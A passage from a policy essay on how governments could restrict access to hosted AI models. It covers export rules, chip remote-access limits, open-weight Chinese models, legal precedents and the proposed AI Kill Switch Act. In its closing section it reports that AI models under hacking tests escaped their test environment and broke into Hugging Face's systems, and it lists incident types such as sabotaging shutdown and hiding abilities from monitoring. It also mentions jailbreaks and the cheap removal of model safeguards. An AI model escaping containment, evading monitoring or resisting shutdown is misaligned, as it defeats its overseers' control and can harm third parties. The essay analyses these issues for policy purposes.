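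According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies across data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work across several linked buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for a permitted purpose and later starts serving Chinese companies. Data centres that were already supplying such companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops and social networks, are exempt.

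The Bureau sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H200s. The clusters that train the strongest models are much larger, but a customer can still do a lot with that many chips. A company that rented 700 of them for a year would have 6.1 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours, on chips of the same generation, for the main training run of its V3 model in 2024. A limit on how many chips a customer has at once doesn't catch a company like this, but Egan and Heim's threshold could, because it adds up calculations over time.

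The limit is looser still for a company that wants to run a model someone else has trained. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. A Chinese company could therefore rent more than 90 such servers, each running a copy of a large open-weight model, without the data centre reaching the limit on that company's account. The rule may well slow Chinese developers who want to train frontier models, but it does little to stop anyone from using a model that already exists.

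The rule also bluntly requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau thinks buyers there are too likely to pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A university in São Paulo therefore faces a delay that an American firm in the same city avoids, because other buyers in Brazil might pass chips on.

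Under a rule of January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security already requires applicants for certain chip export licences to show that the buyer will screen remote users, and to list any who are located in, or owned from, China, Russia or six other places. The Bureau depends on data centres abroad to compile this list honestly. In the November rule, it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The AI developer has no part in this bargaining between governments.

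The November rule has been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time to judge its effect. Even if everyone obeys it, the rule classifies companies by where they are headquartered and does not cover individuals, so it would not have helped Anthropic distinguish a British engineer in Boston from an American colleague.

### Running the model itself

A government could avoid relying on other firms' controls by taking a copy of the model and running it under its own rules. This would solve some of the problems that made the June order fail. The state issues passports and visas, so it can check legal status better than any company, and it could open the service to only the people it chose. No government appears to have done this with a leading model against its developer's wishes, so the requirements described below are estimates.

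A government would first need the model's weights. Copying them is technically easy, since even a very large model fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Getting them is harder, because developers guard them closely and may encrypt them. If the developer refused, officials could turn to a cloud company that hosts the model, but that company might not be able to decrypt the weights. Whether the law would allow any of this is a separate question.

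The weights are useless without software that describes how they fit together and divides the work among many chips. Free programs do this well for open-weight models, whose designs are public. A closed model may have features that no public program supports, and its developer may have tuned the software for a particular make of chip. Anthropic, for instance, runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia. A government with the weights, the wrong chips and none of Anthropic's code would need to do a lot of engineering before it could run Claude.

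A government would also need the parts outside the main model. If officials copied only the weights that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, they would have something close to Mythos without its monitoring. To offer the public anything like Fable, they would also have to take the classifiers and the fallback model, or build replacements.

The amount of hardware a government needed would depend on the number of users. Suppose, using invented figures, that a server with eight chips can answer 100 people at once and that 2 per cent of users are active at any moment. A service for 100,000 officials would have 2,000 active users and need 20 servers. A service for 10 million members of the public would need 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. A state might therefore be able to run the smaller service on machines it already has but need a cloud company for the larger one.

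The developer's staff would probably be the hardest part to replace. Somebody has to keep the service running, watch for misuse and retrain the classifiers when a new jailbreak appears, as Anthropic's staff did in June. A government could more easily order the company to hand over files than make its engineers work well for a new employer. Some engineers would resign, and many of the engineers are foreign nationals, whom the June order would have excluded.

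A copied model would also go out of date. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 within three months, and a state that had just taken over Fable 5 would have had to take over the new model as well to get the improvements. Taking a copy does not stop the developer from serving its own, so the government would also have to order the developer to take the original offline. Citizens might then be reluctant to type their medical worries or business plans into a service run by the state.

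Taking over a model makes more sense as a way to serve a small number of government users than as a way to restrict public access. Even for serving those users, a contract with the developer would usually be quicker, as Amazon's separate cloud region for US agencies shows. A state that cannot get such a contract can download an open-weight model instead.

### Models that anyone can download

Companies already run models without help from the developers. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and has paid none of them. Alibaba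 could not switch these models off, so a government that wanted them switched off would have to deal with Airbnb.

These details come from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In their report of 20 November, the committees' Republican chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models to that of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove. An inspector can find a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into a product that another company buys.

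Even a company willing to stop using a model might need months to replace it. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of them, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months. DoorDash at least knows which models it uses, but an official tracing payments to China would have missed all 25 families because the company paid the developers nothing.

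The committees have reasons to stress the danger, since they want Congress to support American open-weight models. They also acknowledge that running a Chinese model on American servers removes much of the risk that user data will go to China. But American weights, once public, are just as hard to recall as Chinese ones.

The House report also gives an example of how quickly open models can undermine a restriction on a hosted one. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its first Mythos model too dangerous for general release. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks on its own at a level comparable to Mythos. That comparison deserves some caution because American developers benefit when Chinese models look dangerous, but the US standards agency also ranked Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight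 one in cybersecurity so far. The committees estimated that removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power.

If the comparison is right, restricting Mythos gave defenders about five months to find and repair flaws before attackers could download a similar model. That time may have been very valuable. After that, withholding the same level of ability from foreigners would mostly inconvenience people who preferred to buy it from an American company.

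Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The listing doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model weights that Zhipu gives away. A government could order a site that hosts the weights to take them down, which would make the model harder to find for people who had not yet downloaded it. People who already had copies would keep them and could upload them to sites in other countries.

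Governments can still control how law-abiding organisations use open models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of a report's 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These restrictions would need nothing from the developer. The government decides whom it buys from, and it can make honest disclosure a condition of the contract. The restrictions would also be narrow enough that a small bakery could keep using Qwen to answer its emails.

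The committees also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help a power company that bought software without knowing what was in it. But the list would be only as accurate as the suppliers' knowledge, and a supplier may have bought a renamed model without realizing it. Officials would also have to decide when a modified model no longer counts as Chinese. An American firm might retrain Qwen's weights for months on its own data and sell the result under its own name, and a rule that ignored such a model would be easy to evade.

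None of these measures stops someone willing to break the law. The House report cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model to power an open-source hacking tool. A procurement rule would not have affected that attacker.

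## Is using a hosted model an export?

A government that can't precisely restrict a hosted model on its own has to order the developer to do it. In June the US government gave that order under export law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence only for exports and related transfers abroad. But a user of Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets text back, while the model stays on its server. If that exchange exports nothing, Commerce had no power under this law to stop it.

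No court has ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. Lawyers have suggested that the export could be the model's weights, each answer the model gives, or access to the model. How many people a developer has to check depends on which of these counts.

### The provisions in the letter

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* notes that Commerce had never used this provision against a commercially available AI model.

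The other was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS administers under the Act. It allows is-informed letters when there is a risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is the kind of risk Lutnick described. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis. The provision could easily justify a licence requirement for a contractor to Russian military intelligence, but it is much harder to see how it covers an ordinary civilian in Norway.

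Neither provision changes the definition of an export. Under the regulations, a company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States. A deemed export requires the release of "technology" or source code. Technology here means information, such as a blueprint, needed to develop, produce or use another item, and source code is a program in the form that people write and read. In 2016 BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it.

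Analysts disagree about whether the letter covered ordinary use. Mayer Brown, a law firm, reads it as treating access through an API as a release. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this is unclear, because the letter referred to sending or taking the model out of the country and did not specify which layer of the model was controlled.

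Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, supports Mayer Brown's reading. It restored the approved organisations' access to Mythos 5 by removing the need for a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" the model to them, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The organisations regained use of a hosted model but did not receive its weights. They would have needed an exemption only if Commerce counted that use as an export.

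### The weights as the export

Someone who copies a model's weights onto a drive and flies to Shanghai has taken the whole model out of the country. Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law. Treating the weights as the export would cover foreign employees in the United States who can open them, and any company abroad that receives a copy. It wouldn't cover ordinary users, because the weights stay on the server when a customer uses the model.

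In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS began requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally deleted the entry for weights, 4E091, in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. BIS could write a new entry, and Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items, which would let BIS publish the same technical thresholds for every developer.

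Even this theory may not cover foreign staff, because the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports. If weights are object code, a developer can show them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco without a licence, though it may still need one to send them abroad. Like object code, weights are unreadable to people, but they are learned numbers, not a translation of something a programmer wrote. The Biden-era rule classed them as technology, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology.

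Section 734.7 of the regulations also exempts published software. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download can probably rely on this exemption, so the theory would apply mainly to models whose developers keep the weights private.

### Each answer as the export

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that the export is the information in a model's answer. Suppose Fable writes working code for breaking into a power company's network and sends it to a user in Minsk. That code has left the United States. If the user is a Belarusian student in Boston, the provider has released source code to a foreign person, which is what the deemed export rule covers. This theory avoids the question of whether using a model releases the model itself.

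A model's answer counts as an export only if it contains something the regulations control, such as information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks, so a translated letter or a holiday plan would not count. Whether the provider needs a licence can also depend on the user's country, so the same answer might be lawful for a user in London and unlawful without a licence for one in Minsk. Some dangerous-sounding answers would be exempt because they repeat published information, but that exemption would not cover a newly written exploit.

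The theory fits the June letter badly. Lutnick named two models rather than a type of answer, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that the answers did not exist yet, so Commerce was at most restricting potential access to them, and BIS has explained that potential access is not a release.

Commerce could reply that nobody knows in advance which answers will be dangerous, and that blocking all foreign use was the only safe precaution. Rozenshtein points out that this argument works only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. If a filter reliably stops controlled information, there is little reason to also block harmless answers, such as holiday plans.

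### Access as the export

Only the access theory explains the full breadth of the order. It would cover every foreign person who uses the model, whatever they ask it. If serving someone abroad also counts as "sending" the model there, the theory would cover Americans outside the country too.

The main objection comes from BIS itself. Its 2009 opinion on rented computing power and two later ones, from 2011 and 2014, took the position that remote use of cloud services is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that, under BIS's position, a company can let foreigners use software hosted on a US server, provided they can't download it and don't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Fable's users can't download Fable. Some do receive code, but it is code Fable has written, not Fable's own code. If the provider sends them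 something controlled, the second theory applies.

BIS wrote those opinions before any hosted program could write a cyberattack on request, and it could reasonably decide that they no longer suit the technology. But companies have relied on the opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June, so a private letter to one company is a poor way to announce that they no longer apply.

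Commerce's best argument for the access theory is that a foreign laboratory can use distillation to get part of what it would get from the weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the argument.

Harvard Law Review uses a comparison to object code to argue that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make using a hosted model count as a release. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison applies better to foreign users inside the United States than to those abroad, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports.

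Distillation is also a poor reason for restricting everyone. If distillation counts as the export, the export happens only when somebody collects the model's answers in bulk, which a nurse in Leeds who asks ten questions a day is not doing.

The access theory could also let Anthropic claim the exemption for published software. If giving people access releases the model, Anthropic could say that it had already published Fable by offering it to the general public. Harvard Law Review calls the exemption "a plausible out" for the company. I find it less convincing, because Anthropic sold access on conditions, refused some countries and never let users copy the model. The exemption would not help with Mythos 5, because the public never had access to that model.

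Commerce might have found a better basis for the order in sanctions law, which the Treasury administers under a different statute. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the government can restrict access when the rules are written to cover it. But the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and an AI model's answers arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review concludes that no single body of law squarely supports the order.

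### What each theory would require of a developer

| What counts as the export | Whom it reaches | What the developer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who can open them, and recipients abroad | The status of those staff, and where every copy is |
| Each answer | Foreign persons, and probably anyone abroad, who would receive controlled information | The content of the answer, and then perhaps who is asking |
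| Access | Every foreign person, and probably anyone abroad | The legal status and location of every user |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has 10 million US accounts and 200 employees who can open the weights, and that one account holder in 1,000 asks for something controlled. Under the weights theory, the developer checks the immigration status of the 200 employees, which it probably has on file. Under the answers theory, it checks 10,000 account holders. Under the access theory, it checks all 10 million, along with the many people who use the model through a business customer's account.

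Under the answers theory, the developer can also avoid identity checks completely by blocking controlled information for everyone, using the kind of classifier Fable already has. Adapting the classifier would take work, because some dangerous requests don't involve controlled information and some harmless-looking ones do. Still, Anthropic built its June classifier far faster than it has extended its identity check.

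If Lutnick had written that the order applied only to the weights, Anthropic could have kept both models running for its customers that Friday and spent the weekend limiting which employees could open the files. Under the access theory, it had no precise way to comply that night.

### Questions without answers

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions and requested a reply by 26 June. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). The members asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the process that section 4817 requires,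 including interagency review and public notice, before treating the models as emerging technology.

Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at his July hearing that no interagency review had taken place, according to S&P Global. He argued that none was necessary because an is-informed letter doesn't need the sign-offs that a licence does. He may be right about section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but his argument doesn't explain why Commerce could skip the process attached to section 4817, the other provision it cited.

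Legion LegalTech, the company with developers in Canada, sued and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the order went beyond the export and sanctions statutes, and claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, which it had built into its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction.

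Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, reported the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". With Fable back online, Legion would have had trouble showing that it still needed the court to intervene.

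Commerce lifted the controls without abandoning its theory that using a hosted model can be an export. Lutnick announced that a licence is "no longer required" for exports and deemed exports of the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He based this on a new assessment of the risk. If Commerce sends another developer the same kind of letter, that company will face the same unsettled question.

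### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill that could settle part of this question. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they couldn't buy, but its wording is broader. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection, including the internet, from somewhere other than where the item is. A French engineer in Boston who uses a model on a server in Virginia seems to fit that definition, but an American using the same model on holiday in Lisbon doesn't, because she isn't a foreign person.

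According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the government would have to determine that using an item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy before restricting access to it. The government could plausibly make that finding about Mythos.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a narrower version in December 2025. According to IAPS, it covers only rented computing infrastructure, not finished software such as a hosted model. It is also limited to items on the Commerce Control List, which no longer lists model weights. It applies only to governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Senate bill would therefore do little to support an order like the one in June. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms for training models, and suggests that extending the bill to software could be a chance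 to define what BIS may do about AI models.

Many lawyers, including some at Mayer Brown, treat the bill as evidence against the access theory, since the House would probably not have voted to give BIS a power it already had. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt. The bill's sponsors claim only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

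Both versions were still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to pass the bill. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027. In its November rule, BIS avoided relying on the access theory by regulating the chips rather than their rental. But the rule also includes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about whether earlier remote access by Chinese companies was legal.

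### Where China draws the line

China has proposed a rule much closer to the weights theory. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the tests for large models include training with 10^26 calculations (the same figure as in the Biden-era rule), having at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights), or ranking in the world's top ten in certain assessments. Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) adds that China would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data.

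China's draft rules cover the transfer of restricted technology from China to another country. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that installing a large model on servers abroad can count as an export, while use through APIs, apps and websites does not. A bank in Jakarta could therefore send questions to a restricted Chinese model without a licence, but its supplier might need one to install the model in the bank's data centre. The Chinese developer would not have to find out any user's nationality.

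Earlier reports had suggested broader controls. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes a proposal to stop foreign manufacturers from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. The July reports relied on unnamed sources, and officials had not settled the scope, so the October draft may be a retreat or what officials intended all along.

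China has a commercial reason not to restrict hosted services. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing quoted by EconoTimes, thinks China prefers to keep research and intellectual property at home while selling access abroad. But the commerce ministry also wants to prevent misuse, including AI systems that write malicious software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If export rules exempt APIs, only the company's own filters or some other law would stop a foreign criminal from using a hosted Chinese model.

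The draft is lenient on open models. It excludes technology that is already public, and new open releases could qualify for automatic licensing. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, even before the final list. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

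When public comments closed on 15 November, at least one practical question was unresolved. A Chinese company that runs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad may get an automatic licence. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules also cover models they run on servers owned by foreign companies. Customers might still receive only the model's answers, but the weights would be on a foreign company's servers.

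## Can a government make developers build the controls?

The Commerce Department's June letter restricted what Anthropic could do without a licence. Anthropic could comply the same evening by switching off two models, and the letter did not require it to find a way to distinguish foreign users from Americans. A government that wants a precise restriction may have to order the developer to build the controls for it.

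An order to build a control is much harder to write and enforce than an order to take a product offline. An official can check that a product is offline by trying to open it. A new control may require engineering that nobody has done, so officials have to allow time to build it, decide how well it must work and find someone able to test it. A developer that can't or won't build the control can often withdraw the product instead, so the order results in a shutdown.

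Commerce can attach conditions to an export licence, so it could in principle have required a nationality check before letting Anthropic serve foreign users. But Anthropic could have declined those terms and left the models off.

### Phone networks built for wiretaps

The United States has previously ordered a whole industry to build a precise control. In the early 1990s the FBI warned that digital switching and mobile phones were making wiretaps harder. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires phone companies to design their networks to allow court-ordered wiretaps. A company must be able to isolate one subscriber's calls "to the exclusion of any other communications" and deliver them to the police.

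The law requires a result and lets industry decide how to achieve it. It bars law enforcement agencies from dictating the design of equipment, and a company that follows a published industry standard counts as complying. Congress also authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

Even so, the work was slow. Companies originally had until October 1998 to comply, but they and the FBI disagreed over what the standard should include, and regulators moved the main deadline to June 2000. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband providers and many internet phone services, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision the next year.

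CALEA established that Congress can make companies build a targeted capability into a commercial service. It is a weaker precedent for a nationality check, which would require developers to find out which of their users are foreign. Phone companies already knew which line belonged to which subscriber, and the police supplied the name or number to tap. The Act also exempts "information services", a category that probably includes chatbots, so a similar duty for AI developers would need a new law.

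### Apple and the FBI

Without such a law, the FBI asked a court in 2016 to order Apple to do the engineering. The FBI had the locked iPhone of a man who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get round this protection, which meant writing a special version of the phone's software.

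The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions, such as search warrants. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that a court could use the Act to make a phone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The company already used such devices, so the burden was small. Apple argued that its case was different because the software it was told to provide did not exist. It estimated that six to ten people would need two to four weeks to write the software, and warned that other investigators would then want it for other phones.

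The FBI replied that it wanted help with one phone, and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. No higher court ruled on the dispute. The government dropped the case in March 2016 after an outside party found another way into the phone. In a Brooklyn drug case, another magistrate judge had refused a similar request, partly because Congress had considered giving the government such a power and had not done so.

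For AI developers, the dispute therefore left open whether a court can use a general statute to force a company's engineers to do work for the government. Even a win for the FBI would have been of limited use in June 2026, because the All Writs Act supports an existing case or warrant about a particular suspect or device. It would be a strange basis for a permanent system that sorts a model's users.

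### Britain's secret notices

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a communications company a technical capability notice. The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance, and can require it to remove encryption that it has applied itself. The minister must first consider technical feasibility and cost, and a judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge or former judge, must approve the notice. The company can ask for a review, but generally may not reveal that the notice exists.

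In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple can't read them. Apple could not comply without redesigning the feature. Two weeks after the report, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would have to turn it off.

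This is the clearest example of a company withdrawing a product in response to an order to build something. British users lost the protection, and Apple didn't have to create a back door. The withdrawal may not have satisfied the order, which reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple challenged the order before a tribunal, and the US government also objected to it. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October, however, the Financial Times reported a second notice, limited to British users' data.

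A notice of this kind concerns access to communications and data, so Britain could not simply use one to make a developer refuse foreign customers. The secrecy of these notices would also be a poor fit for an AI restriction, since users would soon notice if they had to show their passports to use a model.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

In late February 2026, the US government threatened to use compulsion for the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic remove limits. During the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said publicly that officials had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards, and also to label it a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory, because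 officials were treating Anthropic as a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it.

The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them ahead of other orders. The government could argue that Anthropic already sold Claude to the Pentagon and only had to supply the same product on different terms. That argument is stronger for removing a clause from a contract than for removing a refusal trained into the model. Retraining Claude to do something it declines to do looks more like making a new product, and the regulations under the Act generally let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply.

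No court tested either argument, because the Pentagon chose the supply-chain label instead. The Act has been more useful for getting information. In 2023 President Biden used it to issue an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Act has a weakness as a way to restrict public access, because it is meant to get goods and services for national defence, and checking the passports of Fable's ordinary customers would not count as either.

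### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would give the government a more direct power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to restrict or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, could order them to use it after certain incidents.

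The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

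The revenue test leaves a gap if "such technology" means one particular model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so on that reading Anthropic would have had no duties for it until 2027. CISA could avoid this by counting a company's covered models together. A developer that only publishes a model's weights would also be exempt, because it offers no hosted service, though a company that earned enough from hosting the model could be covered.

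Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing answers;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend access for an account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the department identifies as risky;
- shut the system down.

The risk of a serious incident, as defined in the bill, can justify a suspension, but so can the risk of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service.

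The third ability is targeted restriction. Providers can already suspend an account, but suspending one of the many users behind a business customer's account may be harder. A strict rule could force Anthropic to make those customers identify each user by a code. The bill's term "use pattern" seems to refer to what a classifier would detect, or software that looks for hundreds of variations on the same forbidden question. The bill doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so CISA would have to decide how many harmless users a provider could suspend along with the risky ones.

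CISA would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, matched to how severe and immediate a risk is. A company might slow the model down, limit users' access, reduce its computing power, or disable one capability. It might also move work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, much as Fable passes blocked questions to Opus. Disabling one capability is the hardest of these to guarantee, since neither classifiers nor unlearning is fully reliable. CISA would have to consider these measures but not adopt them, so it could still require just an off switch.

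CISA's binding rules are due within 90 days, but its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down aren't due until 180 days, so companies might have to meet the rules before they have the guidance. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* also warns that developers may find a kill switch difficult to implement.

#### Emergency orders and appeals

The department must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that a covered incident has occurred. It can then issue an emergency order, which must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records and, as far as it can, tell users how the order affects them. CISA would check compliance through audits, inspections or data from the system, and the department would report to Congress.

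The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The department then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. If these deadlines had applied in June, Anthropic would have had to file its request by Sunday 14 June and would have had an answer by Friday 19 June, 11 days before Commerce lifted the controls. The bill gives this route only to the company, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would need another legal basis for a challenge.

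Fines run up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that sold $500 million a year of access to its models would take in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower maximum would exceed its daily sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the higher maximum would be about 15 per cent of daily sales. The department must hold a hearing before fining anyone and take good-faith efforts into account. Minor violations that the company fixes within 30 days don't count. As with the June letter, a company can be punished for leaving too many users connected but not for cutting off too many.

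DW points out that, even with the Act in force, the government would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The audits would help CISA catch a company that had not built a control, but catching a mediocre control would take testers who understood the system nearly as well as its engineers. Under a separate proposal from six lawmakers, also described by DW, accredited outside auditors would examine the most powerful models and could do some of this testing.

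At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, he would have to reintroduce it, but by then he would chair the House Democratic caucus and his party would control the chamber.

### Would the bill have helped in June?

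Representatives Lieu and Moran claim that their bill would make developers build the controls. A press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It presents the bill as a response to that episode and to a July break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into the site's systems.

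The bill's definitions fit neither case well. They list four kinds of incident, all of which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Incident that allows an emergency order | The Fable jailbreak in June | The Hugging Face break-in in July |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down | No | None reported |
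| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No | No such harm reported |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring | No | Unclear |
| The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | Doubtful, because it did what a user asked | Arguable |

Amazon's researchers were looking for weaknesses in Fable, so what they found probably falls under the bill's exception for testing. An official could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, although the goal came from the user and the bill's examples describe a system acting against instructions or changing its own safety restrictions. If a criminal had used the same jailbreak, the clearest ground for an order would have been the damage, but only once it reached 10 deaths or $100 million.

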